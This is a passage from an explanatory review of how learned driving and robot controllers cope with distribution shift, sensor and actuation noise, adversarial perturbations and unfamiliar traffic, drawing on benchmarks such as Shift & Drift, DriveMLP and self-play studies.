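# Robustness of learned controllers in driving and robotics: unfamiliar conditions, adversaries and specifications

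## What is a learned controller, and what does it mean for it to be robust?

A learned controller is a program, usually a neural network, that turns sensor readings into steering, braking or joint commands, and whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules an engineer wrote. Learned controllers drive cars, keep legged robots upright and move robot arms. Training leaves out some conditions, so every learned controller eventually meets a situation unlike the ones it was trained on, such as a wet road, a heavier load or a camera remounted at a slightly different angle.

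Robustness is, roughly, how well the controller copes when that happens. The word has several technical meanings, and a controller can be robust in one sense while failing badly in another. To understand a claim of robustness, readers need to know what changed, how the change came about, and how the testers scored the result.

### The control loop

A controller works in a loop. It receives an observation, such as a camera image or a list of nearby vehicles and their speeds, and outputs an action, which changes the world and therefore the next observation. Control differs in this way from a task like labelling photographs, where a wrong label has no effect on the next photograph. If a car drifts slightly to the left, its next image is taken from too far left. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, give the example of a minor lane-centring error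 that builds up until the vehicle leaves the drivable area.

The standard mathematical model of the loop is the Markov decision process (MDP). As Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, set it out, an MDP has five parts:

- a set of states $S$, for instance every combination of speed and distance to the obstacle ahead;
- a set of actions $A$, for instance brake pressures;
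- transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, which give the chance of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$;
- a reward $r(s,a)$, a number that scores each step;
- a discount factor $\gamma$, which makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on how the car got there. A controller, or policy, is a rule $\pi(a \mid s)$ for choosing actions, and its value is the discounted reward it collects on average from a starting state:

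$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots \,\big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ of a run that begins in state $s$.

The discount factor $\gamma$ determines how much later outcomes count in the controller's training. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and ten decisions a second, a collision four seconds away carries about two thirds of the weight of a collision now. The effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is 100 steps, or ten seconds.

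Real controllers rarely receive the full state. A camera does not measure the grip between tyre and road, and a distance sensor gives noisy readings. The model therefore also needs the probability $p(o \mid s)$ of observing $o$ when the true state is $s$, and the controller has to act on $o$.

### A braking example

A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) starts braking 40 m before a stationary obstacle. Its stopping distance is $v^2/2a$, where $v$ is the speed and $a$ the deceleration. On a dry road, the car decelerates at 6 m/s² and stops in 33.3 m, 6.7 m short of the obstacle. On a wet road that allows only 3.5 m/s², it needs 57.1 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 11 m/s.

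Both decelerations are fairly cautious. The Texas road agency's design guidance, TxDOT's *Stopping Sight Distance*, assumes 11.2 ft/s² (3.4 m/s²). About 90 per cent of drivers brake harder than that, and at that rate they can keep control of the steering on a wet surface. Modern cars slow much faster when the driver brakes as hard as possible. *Vehicle Deceleration Levels during Wet-to-Dry Transitions on an Asphalt Surface* (Ahrens, Arnold and colleagues, 2026) reports averages of 0.90 and 0.96 g for two cars with anti-lock brakes on dry asphalt, and 0.79 and 0.82 g on wet. At 0.79 g the car in the example would stop in 26 m. So 3.5 m/s² represents a designer's safety allowance or a road much slicker than the one in those tests, not ordinary rain.

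When the controller has trained only on dry roads, nothing in its training favours braking earlier than 40 m. If the reward includes a term for progress, braking earlier lowers the reward, and the optimal braking distance moves towards 33.3 m, where the car only just stops. Feedback does not prevent a crash on a wet road either. The controller may detect within a fraction of a second that the car is slowing too little, but by then no more grip is available. To avoid the crash, it would have had to brake 17 m sooner or reach the braking point at no more than 16.7 m/s.

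*Learning to Be Cautious* (2021) tested policies in a simulated driving task. Training very clearly rewarded speed, but it never put obstacles on the road itself, so it gave no clear signal that hitting one there was bad. When obstacles did appear on the road, ordinary policies almost always drove at full speed. Policies trained to allow for their uncertainty about the reward drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles.

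### Reward, example and rule

Reinforcement learning (RL) finds a policy by trial and error. The controller acts, usually in a simulator, and an algorithm adjusts the network so that actions leading to more reward become more likely. Imitation learning uses recorded pairs of observation $o_i$ and expert action $y_i$ instead of a reward, and minimises the average mismatch $\mathcal{L}(y_i, \pi_\theta(o_i))$ over the network's parameters $\theta$. A rule-based controller is not trained. An engineer writes its rules, such as how large a gap to keep at each speed, as in the Intelligent Driver Model, a widely used formula for following the car ahead.

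Imitation dominates in driving because it scales well to large recordings of human drivers. *DriveMLP* (2026) points out that strong RL results have often needed either heavily engineered rewards or simulation on an enormous scale. But the errors of a controller trained by imitation can compound. Karkus, Igl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving*, attribute this to training the network on separate recorded moments, whereas when it drives, its own actions determine what comes next. Expert recordings contain few recoveries, since experts seldom get into trouble. With RL, the controller does learn from the consequences of its own actions, but it often needs millions of interactions, and it optimises whatever the reward measures, even where the reward is wrong. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*, conclude that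 imitation suits the initial stage of training, as a "policy bootstrapper", and RL suits the refinement that follows.

Hand-written rules can compete with learned planners. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025), in *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, found that many imitation-trained planners proposed worse trajectories than a simple rule-based lane-follower. With an extended set of rules, they then beat the learned planners in rare and highly interactive scenarios. Rules can still fail. In the braking example, an engineer who computes the braking point with $a = 6$ causes the same crash as the network. But the engineer's assumption is in one line of code, where somebody can find and change it, while the network's is spread over its weights.

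### What can differ from training

A difference between training conditions and the conditions of use is a distribution shift. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, locate such shifts by splitting one turn of the loop into its factors:

$$p(s, o, a, s', r) = p(s)\; p(o \mid s)\; p(a \mid s, o)\; p(s' \mid s, a)\; p(r \mid s, a, s').$$

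They define a shift as a change in the mechanism behind at least one factor, so a controller that visits new states only because it has learned something has not undergone a shift.

The factor $p(o \mid s)$ describes what the sensors show for a given state of the world. Dirt on the lens, a lower resolution or a moved camera changes the picture even when the world stays the same.

The term $p(s' \mid s, a)$ describes how the vehicle or robot responds, and the wet road changes this term. Such a change does not always reduce performance much at first. In *Control of rough terrain vehicles using deep reinforcement learning* (2021), a controller trained at a friction coefficient of 0.7 lost little performance until friction fell below 0.4. With a load on board and friction above 0.8, however, a fair portion of runs ended because the vehicle tilted past its roll limit. Some designs keep quantities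 that may shift, such as friction, outside the network. The racing controller in *Learning Autonomous Race Driving with Action Mapping Reinforcement Learning* (2024) passes its commands through a function with an adjustable friction limit, which a team can lower for worn tyres or a wet track. The car then stays within the new limit, but it needs a few more episodes of training to return to near-optimal lap times.

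The behavior of other agents has no factor of its own because, from the point of view of a single car, other drivers are part of the environment. If they become more aggressive, the transition probabilities change, just as they do when rain reduces friction. The two kinds of change are still worth distinguishing because other drivers, unlike friction, react to what the car does.

The reward factor, $p(r \mid s, a, s')$, describes what the controller is asked to do. It can change, for example, when a delivery robot tuned for speed is told to protect fragile cargo. Researchers commonly test robustness to such changes by altering the reward in simulation. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) altered the reward in simulated locomotion tasks and scored performance under the original reward. For two of the simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Walker2d,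 returns dropped sharply as the alteration grew, whichever of the two training methods was used.

The remaining two factors can also change, though this is easy to forget. The starting situation $p(s)$ changes when a car trained on motorways begins its trip on a narrow road with a roundabout. The factor $p(a \mid s, o)$ can change even without retraining, for example when engineers run the network at lower numerical precision to fit the onboard computer.

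Robustness to one of these changes is weak evidence of robustness to the others. Wibowo and colleagues illustrate this with results from *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that disturbs different points of the loop. A HalfCheetah controller trained with PPO, a common RL algorithm, scored 5,751 without disturbance. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 cut the score by 84 per cent, to 901, when added to its observations, and by 34 per cent, to 3,790, when added to its actions. Noise of the same size may not be equally severe in both places, so this does not prove that sensing is the weaker point in general. Which method is more robust can also depend on the change. On simulated hand-manipulation tasks, PIE-G lost about 30 per cent of its success rate under the hardest colour changes and 81 per cent under the hardest camera changes, while another method,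 SGQN, lost 64 and 43 per cent respectively.

A controller also cannot always detect a shift from its observations. Wibowo and colleagues describe an agent that starts on the left 70 per cent of the time. If it now starts on the left only 30 per cent of the time, but its camera has also become mirrored, it still observes "left" in 70 per cent of starts. It can detect the change only once it moves, because its motion appears mirrored.

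### Accident and adversary

*Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025) separates natural shifts, which arise from the environment (rain, for example), the sensors or unusual objects, from attacks that somebody designs. An adversary is a person, a program or a purely mathematical opponent that chooses disturbances to make the controller fail. It must have a perturbation budget, which limits how large its disturbances may be, because an adversary without limits can always make the controller fail.

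The same physical quantity can vary randomly or be controlled by an adversary. Suppose the car brakes when its sensor reports a gap of 40 m, and the sensor can be wrong by up to 7 m. If the errors are random and independent from one reading to the next, one that overstates the gap does little harm, because another reading follows a moment later. An adversary with the same 7 m limit overstates the gap by the full 7 m every time. The car then starts braking at a true distance of 33 m, but it needs 33.3 m to stop even on a dry road.

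Modelling an adversary is useful even when no attacker exists, because the adversary can represent bad luck. Gu and colleagues treat the adversarial case as a zero-sum game, in which the opponent gains exactly what the controller loses. They note that this approach also suits designers who only want acceptable behaviour in the worst case.

### Three meanings of "robust"

In the first sense, a controller is robust if its average performance falls little when conditions vary. To test this, evaluators draw conditions from some distribution and compare the mean score with the score in training conditions. Most benchmark figures, including those above, measure this kind of robustness.

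The second sense of robustness is performance in the worst case within a stated set $U$ of possible worlds. If $V_P(\pi)$ is the value of controller $\pi$ in world $P$, this is $\min_{P \in U} V_P(\pi)$, which some training methods maximise directly. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this formulation and lets the attacker act on any component of the MDP, including the observations and the transitions.

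In the third sense, robustness is the margin by which a controller meets a requirement. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. STL comes with a "robustness" function that measures how far a run satisfies or violates the requirement. This robustness margin is positive if the requirement holds and negative if it does not. Because the shared term can cause confusion, *Adversarial Learning of Robust and Safe Controllers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), which works with STL, cautions that in a closely related RL method "robustness" refers to cumulative reward under varying test conditions, not to the STL measure.

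In the braking example, comparing a controller that brakes at 40 m with one that brakes at 60 m shows how the three differ. The margin is the distance left over after the car stops or, as a negative number, the extra distance it needed to stop in time.

| Deceleration the road allows | Stopping distance | Margin, braking at 40 m | Margin, braking at 60 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 33.3 m | +6.7 m | +26.7 m |
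| 3.5 m/s² | 57.1 m | −17.1 m | +2.9 m |
| 3 m/s² | 66.7 m | −26.7 m | −6.7 m |

Suppose 95 of 100 stops take place on the dry road and five on the wet road at 3.5 m/s². The mean margin of the 40 m controller falls from 6.7 m to 5.5 m, so it looks robust in the first sense, even though it crashes in all five wet stops. In the second sense, over the set of roads from 3.5 to 6 m/s², it fails and the 60 m controller passes. If the set extends down to 3 m/s², both fail, so a worst-case claim depends on which roads the set includes. The margin describes a single run, so +6.7 m on a dry road is a good result but gives no information about rain. *Uncertainty-Aware Signal Temporal Logic Inference* (2021) combines the last two senses by taking the smallest margin over a whole set of runs, in its case trajectories known only to within some interval.

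The 60 m controller also has a drawback. Roads are nearly always dry, and on dry roads it loses time for protection that isn't needed.

### Adversarial specifications

A specification is a precise statement of what the controller must achieve or avoid. An adversarial specification is a requirement that must hold even when the environment's moves are chosen to break it. The term does not refer here to a requirement that an attacker has tampered with, or to a description of the attacks a tester plans to run.

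The idea predates most deep RL for driving. *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints* (Wen, Ehlers and Topcu, 2015) computes a broad set of responses that satisfy a specification against an adversarial environment, then uses learning to choose the best-performing behaviour from that set. *Learning Optimal Strategies for Temporal Tasks in Stochastic Games* (2021) argues that hostile inputs usually cannot be reduced to small perturbations, and models them as the moves of a separate player.

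For the car, "stop before the obstacle" becomes an adversarial specification when it must hold for "whatever deceleration between 3.5 and 6 m/s² the road allows". The conditions a specification allows matter as much as the requirement. If the environment may also place the obstacle 10 m ahead of a car travelling at 20 m/s, no controller can meet the specification. Stopping in time would take a deceleration of 20 m/s², about twice the best dry-road average that Ahrens and colleagues measured.

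## How do learned driving controllers degrade on unfamiliar roads and with imperfect vehicles?

A controller has difficulty on an unfamiliar road because the road differs from those it trained on and because its own errors carry the car to positions absent from the training data. The second problem occurs even on familiar roads, and researchers have known of it since the first imitation-trained controllers of the late 1980s.

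### Compounding error

The lane-centring error that builds up until the car leaves the road is an example of compounding error. Each mistake takes an imitation-trained car further from the states the expert visited, so the next mistake is likely to be larger.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classical bounds. Suppose the controller picks a wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ in the states the expert visits, a run lasts $T$ decisions, and each bad step costs at most 1. If $J$ is the expected total cost of a run, $\pi$ the controller and $\pi^*$ the expert, then

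$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon.$$

The bound contains $T^2$ because the first mistake can happen at any of $T$ steps and can spoil all the remaining steps, of which there are up to $T$. The bound is tight, meaning that plain imitation does this badly on some problems.

Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), lets the learner drive. The expert then states what the right action would have been in every state the learner reached, these corrections join the old data, and the network trains again on everything. After enough rounds the bound becomes

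$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1).$$

Here $\epsilon_N$ is the best available controller's error rate on the states visited during training, $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately, and $O(1)$ is a constant that does not grow with $T$.

Suppose a car's controller makes ten decisions a second, with one mistake per thousand decisions. A 15-second drive then has $T = 150$ steps. If a single mistake leaves the car off course for the rest of the drive, it spends about 11 of those 150 steps off course on average. Over 30 seconds, it spends about 41 of 300. If one mistake instead causes at most five bad steps, the averages are at most 0.75 and 1.5. Doubling the length of the drive roughly quadruples the time off course in the first case and only doubles it in the second.

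Ross and colleagues tested this on a racing game in which a kart can fall off the track. Training on more laps of expert driving did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds of training and never fell after 15.

Corrections only help if the car can still recover. In the braking example, a car that has passed its last braking point will hit the obstacle whoever takes over, so $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the quadratic growth returns. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves more generally that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can improve on quadratic growth, even if it can query the expert during training.

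Both bounds treat an action as either right or wrong, but steering and braking are continuous, so a controller is nearly always slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that in this setting the error can grow exponentially with the length of the run for broad classes of imitation algorithms. For example, if a car starts 1 cm off its line and the deviation grows by 10 per cent at every decision, it is 1.2 m off after 50 decisions. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), no change to the learning procedure can avoid this in general. The paper instead studies two other remedies, executing short sequences of actions at a time and collecting data that deliberately strays from the expert's path.

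All of these are worst cases. They show that such problems exist, but not how much of ordinary driving resembles them.

### Five planners in five new cities

*Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured the two difficulties separately, with one track for new roads and another for execution errors. Both use nuPlan, a simulator built on more than 1,500 hours of recorded driving in Las Vegas, Pittsburgh, Boston and Singapore. Planners in nuPlan receive a list of roads and objects, so they don't interpret images. Each 15-second run is scored out of 100 for progress, distance from danger, speed-limit compliance and comfort. A serious violation, such as an at-fault collision, sets the score to zero. Other road users either replay their recorded movements ("non-reactive") or follow the Intelligent Driver Model ("reactive").

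The benchmark compares five planners:

- PDM-Closed is rule-based. It proposes several lane-following trajectories, simulates each one internally and takes the best.
- PlanTF is a neural network that learned by imitation to output a trajectory.
- PLUTO adds a layer of hand-written rules to an imitation-trained network.
- Diffusion Planner, also imitation-trained, generates a trajectory by gradually removing noise from a random one.
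- CaRL learned by RL, on up to a billion simulated steps.

To test planners on new roads, Canevaro and colleagues converted drone recordings of traffic into 1,182 nuPlan scenarios: 490 in Sindelfingen, 206 in Stuttgart, 205 in Munich, 180 in San Francisco and 101 in Berlin. A drone records road users that a car's own sensors would miss, so a planner that leaves the recorded path still meets all the traffic. The new scenarios contain many more pedestrians and cyclists than the familiar test, Val14, which has 1,118 scenarios from the original cities. The planners received no further training.

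The table gives the non-reactive results. The last two columns refer to the new cities.

| Planner | Val14 | New cities | Munich only | Runs without an at-fault collision (%) | Progress relative to the human (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | 93.87 | 72.57 | 57.59 | 89.25 | 83.29 |
| PDM-Closed | 92.84 | 48.07 | 57.02 | 89.25 | 50.21 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.87 | 37.49 | 21.50 | 78.93 | 48.65 |
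| PLUTO | 92.88 | 36.74 | 45.57 | 88.98 | 39.14 |
| PlanTF | 84.27 | 34.00 | 29.24 | 86.04 | 36.22 |
| Replay of the human driver | 96.39 | 90.71 | 90.00 | 100.00 | 99.13 |

On familiar roads, four of the five planners score within about four points of each other. In the new cities, CaRL, the RL planner, loses 21 points, while each of the others loses at least 44. Diffusion Planner does worst in Munich, where it scores 21.50, 76 per cent below its score on familiar roads. Canevaro and colleagues conclude that CaRL degrades more gracefully and offer three possible reasons: its reward resembles the score, exploration during training forced it to recover from its own mistakes, and it trained in both kinds of traffic.

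### Is it reinforcement learning that helps?

CaRL leads PDM-Closed because it makes more progress, not because it avoids more collisions. PDM-Closed covered less than a fifth of the human's distance in a third of its non-reactive runs, while CaRL did so in fewer than one in ten. The two have the same collision rate in non-reactive traffic, and in reactive traffic PDM-Closed finishes 90.10 per cent of its runs without an at-fault collision, against 84.43 per cent for CaRL. However, a car that barely moves has fewer chances to hit anything. Dividing the collision rates by the progress figures, a crude adjustment, puts CaRL clearly ahead in non-reactive traffic and level with PDM-Closed in reactive traffic.

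CaRL's lead over PDM-Closed also depends heavily on one town. Sindelfingen supplies 41 per cent of the scenarios, and there CaRL scores 73.51 to PDM-Closed's 27.22. Averaged over the scenarios in the other four cities, the lead is about nine points, compared with 24.5 overall. In Munich, where Diffusion Planner failed badly, it is 0.57 points.

Then there is the reward. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, deliberately designed it so that the best possible behaviour under the reward is also the best under the benchmark's metric. At each step the planner receives

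$$r_t = RC_t \prod_i p_{t,i} \;-\; c,$$

where $RC_t$ is the percentage of the route completed in that step. Each factor $p_{t,i}$ lies between 0 and 1 and drops below 1 during a lesser violation such as speeding. A collision ends the run, which cuts off all later reward, and costs a further $c = 1$. Their nuPlan version adds a small bonus for every step survived. The choice of reward matters a great deal to what RL produces. With an older and more elaborate reward, the same algorithm sometimes learned to wait at green lights, because it could collect more reward by standing still at the next red.

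Part of CaRL's advantage may come from training on an objective similar to the benchmark score, which the imitation planners did not do. This can't be the whole explanation, because PDM-Closed's rules also favor roughly the behavior the benchmark rewards, and the planner still lost nearly half its score.

The scoring also changed between the two tests. Under nuPlan's default thresholds, the human drivers in the new recordings scored about 65, mostly because the metric counted safe manoeuvres as violations. Canevaro and colleagues therefore loosened the thresholds, which brought the humans back to about 90. A planner may now stray 3 m outside the drivable area instead of 0.3 m, and the minimum time to collision is 0.5 seconds instead of 1. The change is reasonable, but it means that the fall from 93.87 to 72.57 is between scores on two different scales. It may also have favoured some planners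 over others, such as CaRL, which overtook parked vehicles in the opposite lane, because the limits for driving against traffic rose too. Canevaro and colleagues give a score under the defaults only for the human drivers, so the effect on the ranking is unknown.

Reactive traffic changes the ranking of the other planners. PLUTO's score in the new cities rises from 36.74 to 63.03, while CaRL's falls to 70.27. So a planner's score can depend on how the simulated drivers behave, and the planner may even overfit to that behavior.

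CaRL is the only RL planner in the comparison. It differs from the others in its reward, closed-loop training and network, and Canevaro and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet separated the effects of these differences. Before their benchmark, Jaeger and colleagues had not tested CaRL outside its training towns, and they had already noticed that it had trouble with pedestrians. The new-city results show only that this planner keeps moving where the others stop or crash.

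### A car that does not obey exactly

The second track leaves the road alone and disturbs the car. At every step the planner commands an acceleration $a$ and a steering rate $\dot\delta$, and the simulator adds an error to each:

$$a_{\text{applied}} = a_{\text{cmd}} + x^{a}_k, \qquad \dot\delta_{\text{applied}} = \dot\delta_{\text{cmd}} + x^{\delta}_k.$$

In the first noise model every error is a fresh draw from a normal distribution, $x_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$, which imitates mechanical jitter. In the second, an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, each error grows out of the last one:

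$$x_{k+1} = (1 - \theta\,\Delta t)\,x_k + \sigma\sqrt{\Delta t}\;z_k, \qquad z_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

Here $\Delta t$ is the time between steps. The factor in front of $x_k$ is below 1, so old errors fade at a rate of $\theta = 2$ per second and typically last about half a second. This model represents slower disturbances, such as a crosswind. Both models use the same three levels of $\sigma$: 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 rad/s for the steering rate, and 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 m/s² for acceleration.

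Scores on Val14 in non-reactive traffic, averaged over three random seeds, fell as follows at the highest level:

| Planner | No noise | Independent noise | Correlated noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | 93.87 | 88.40 | 87.08 |
| PDM-Closed | 92.84 | 76.46 | 70.45 |
| PLUTO | 92.88 | 67.87 | 63.39 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.87 | 63.40 | 52.90 |
| PlanTF | 84.27 | 51.97 | 42.69 |

Correlated noise degraded every planner's driving more than independent noise did, even though its standard deviation is smaller at the same $\sigma$, settling at $\sigma/\sqrt{2\theta}$, which is $\sigma/2$ here. It is more harmful because its errors keep the same sign for a while and add up, whereas independent errors partly cancel. In one example, Diffusion Planner drifted from the centre of its lane over several seconds and then crossed into oncoming traffic, while CaRL stayed in the centre.

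The noise results are much better evidence for CaRL than the results from new cities. The roads and thresholds are the same with and without noise, and the differences are well outside the spread between seeds, which was 4.89 points for CaRL and 7.52 for Diffusion Planner under correlated noise. The pattern also fits the theory of compounding error, since a controller trained on its own mistakes should cope better with being pushed off course.

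CaRL outputs acceleration and steering directly, whereas most nuPlan planners output a trajectory that a separate tracking controller turns into commands. Jaeger and colleagues found that the choice of tracking controller affects the score even when the trajectory comes from a human driver, so some of the difference under noise may come from the tracker. The noise is also a standard stress test, not a model of any particular car's faults.

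When Canevaro and colleagues combined the two tracks, noise lowered the planners' scores further in the new cities, but by less than on familiar roads, because planners that already fail most scenarios have fewer points to lose. Strong correlated noise lowered PDM-Closed's score by 22 points on Val14 and by seven in the new cities. PlanTF's score fell by 42 and 11 points, respectively.

### Changing the training and keeping the network

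*DriveMLP* helps to separate the method of training from the reward. Its reward contains no measure of progress, comfort or speed limits. The planner drives through a recorded scene and earns reward for staying close to where the human was. The main term is

$$r^{\text{pos}}_t = \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{3}\,\frac{\delta_t}{\kappa_t}\right),$$

where $\delta_t$ is the distance between the car and the human's recorded position, and $\kappa_t$ is how far the human moved in that step, so that the tolerance grows with speed. A second term compares speeds. The goal is therefore imitation, while the method is RL.

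With the same small network, ordinary imitation scored 53.64 on Val14 in non-reactive traffic and 32.36 in reactive traffic, while the RL version scored 90.38 and 86.51. Some of the gain came from rules that ended a training run whenever the car left the road or hit something. Without the collision rule, the non-reactive score fell to 80.08. Still, the reward was very different from the metric, so a gain this large suggests that closed-loop training matters in its own right.

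With strong noise added to its commands, the planner still scored above 82 in reactive traffic, while Diffusion Planner fell to nearly 40. Half of Diffusion Planner's training samples were artificially perturbed to teach it to recover. This was not enough, probably because the perturbations were fixed in advance, whereas an RL planner practises on the mistakes it currently makes.

Adding the car's speed, acceleration and steering angle as inputs raised the RL version's non-reactive score from 78.79 to 90.38, but lowered that of an imitation-trained transformer from 61.25 to 54.76. In recordings, a car's current motion predicts its next motion very well, so an imitator can learn to continue that motion without learning the reason for it. Researchers call this error causal confusion, and it isn't penalized until the network is driving.

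RL made DriveMLP robust to being knocked off its path, but not noticeably better at manoeuvres it had never seen. The training data contained no scenarios labelled as the start of a left turn. On these, in non-reactive traffic, DriveMLP scored 88.55 and Diffusion Planner scored 86.71. The two were nearly level on a harder test set, at 65.36 and 65.73. In 80 hand-made scenarios of rare situations, DriveMLP scored 37.07, well below the 49.27 of PLUTO without its rules. *DriveMLP* and *Shift & Drift* share five authors, so they do not independently confirm each other.

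### Night, snow and cities through a camera

Darkness and rain can degrade controllers that work from camera images, but not planners that receive a list of objects. In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) trained networks to output steering and throttle from images, then changed the scene (rural or urban), season, weather, time of day and type of road user, one to three at a time. They tested the networks in closed loop in VISTA, a photorealistic simulator based on real recordings, and counted a run as successful if the car completed 200 steps, or just under seven seconds. All these controllers learned by imitation, so the study doesn't show whether RL would have done better.

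Going from countryside to city lowered success by 31.15 per cent on average, and going from day to night lowered it by 31.00 per cent. Replacing cars with animals lowered it by 10.27 per cent, and rain by 6.86 per cent. Mallak and Maalouf's detailed results include larger drops, of 67.4 per cent from night to day and 84.63 per cent from autumn to spring, although they call the first two the largest single drops. The direction of a change evidently matters, since a controller trained by day loses less at night than one trained at night loses by day.

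The effects of combined changes were not additive either. City and night together reduced performance by 28.63 per cent, slightly less than either alone, perhaps because street lighting restores some of the edges that darkness hides. A change from spring to summer combined with nightfall reduced it by 81.02 per cent, but changing scene, weather and road users together reduced it by only 22.3 per cent. The number of changes is therefore a poor guide to how hard a situation will be, and testing each factor alone can miss the worst cases.

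The biggest improvement came from vision models pretrained on huge collections of images. Mallak and Maalouf froze such a model and trained only a small driving network on its output. Average success in unfamiliar conditions rose from 57.2 per cent to 84.0 with DINO, 86.4 with CLIP and 88.5 with BLIP-2. With three factors changed, success stayed above 85 per cent with all three models but fell to 49.43 per cent for the network without pretrained features.

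The gain in robustness comes with slower decisions. The plain network needs 16.8 milliseconds per decision, DINO about 40, CLIP about 67 and BLIP-2 2,355. A car at 20 m/s covers 47 m while BLIP-2 makes one decision, more than the 40 m it had for braking in the earlier example. CLIP's success rate is two points lower than BLIP-2's, but it is about 35 times faster, so BLIP-2 is a poor choice for a car despite being the most robust network in the table.

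Mallak and Maalouf report that success rose by 11.8 points when the number of recorded drives increased from five to 14, but the five drives were recorded in spring and the 14 in summer. The same network reached 52.4 per cent with five summer drives, so the extra summer drives added only 4.8 points. The choice of data can matter as much as the amount. Adding rural nights to a training set of rural summer days raised daytime success in the city from 60.6 to 70.1 per cent, but lowered success in the original conditions by 1.7 points. Showing the network the last 16 frames instead of one lowered average success to 49.2 per cent, although the extra frames might be expected to help in poor visibility.

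### Adapting on the road

If training cannot cover every condition, a controller might adapt after deployment. In *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prepare for this by training two additions to an existing driving model before deployment, using simulations of what would have happened had the car left its recorded path. One addition proposes alternative trajectories, the other estimates their long-term value, and the car follows the trajectory with the highest estimate. This improved driving in familiar, unfamiliar and safety-critical scenes in a photorealistic simulator. Like DAgger, the method supplies data about states the expert never visited, but it needs no expert to label them.

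Lemmel, Resch and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving via Real-Time Recurrent RL*, let the network's weights change while the car drives. Their controllers first learned by imitation. A reinforcement learning algorithm then updated the network at every time step, using a reward for staying on the line and steering smoothly. They tested this on a one-tenth-scale car following a line on a laboratory floor. After 100 seconds, they added 0.1 radians to every steering command, about 19 per cent of the steering range, similar to the effect of misaligned wheels.

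| Disturbance | Reward per lap before | First full lap after | Best lap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering offset | 1901 | −4854 | −1708 |
| Steering offset | 2418 | −2376 | −1064 |
| Steering offset and sunlight | 1779 | −1307 | −938 |

The best laps recovered about 47, 27 and 12 per cent of the reward lost to the disturbance, and all three rewards were still negative. These figures do not support Lemmel and colleagues' statement that the rewards returned to levels comparable to the initial ones. In a simulation with a larger offset, the average reward improved for all three types of network they tried, but for two of them the spread between runs was greater than the improvement.

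The method also needs a reward while the car is driving. In the laboratory, the car could compute its distance from the line because the researchers had mapped the floor beforehand. With badly chosen settings, the simulated car braked more and more until it stopped. Lemmel and colleagues strongly discourage using the method to steer vehicles that carry people, because a neural network is hard to verify, and harder when its weights keep changing.

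## Do controllers trained in simulated traffic cope with road users who behave differently?

The results from *Shift & Drift* raised the possibility that planners overfit to the behaviour of simulated drivers. Most driving simulators offer only drivers that replay recordings or follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), so a controller encounters little variety in their behaviour during training. Self-play replaces these drivers with copies of the controller.

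### How self-play works

One round of training runs as follows:

1. The simulator places a crowd of road users on a map and gives each a destination.
2. A single network controls all of them. At every step it runs once per road user, with that road user's own view of the scene as input.
3. Each road user collects its own reward, for instance for reaching waypoints, and its own penalties, for instance for collisions.
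4. An RL algorithm, usually PPO, updates the network from everybody's experience, and the new version drives every vehicle in the next round.

In self-play, the traffic improves as the controller improves, so nobody has to design harder exercises. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, tracked this improvement at a simulated bottleneck where an obstruction forces several motorway lanes into one. After 100 million steps of experience, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they avoided each other but could not merge across several lanes. After 100 billion, all of them got through reliably.

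However, the self-play objective has a weakness. If $J(\pi, \rho)$ is the average reward of a controller $\pi$ in traffic that behaves according to $\rho$, self-play trains $\pi$ for a high $J(\pi, \pi)$, because the simulated traffic also follows $\pi$. A car on a public road needs a high $J(\pi, \rho)$ for many different $\rho$, which a high $J(\pi, \pi)$ doesn't guarantee.

Suppose two cars meet on a hill at a gap wide enough for one. Either the uphill car or the downhill car could wait, and both rules work equally well if both drivers follow the same one. Copies of a network trained together will settle on one rule and never crash. But when a car controlled by that network meets a driver who follows the other rule, either both go or both wait. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, describe this as a key limitation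 of pure self-play, which can produce "effective but alien driving conventions".

### Gigaflow and its varied copies

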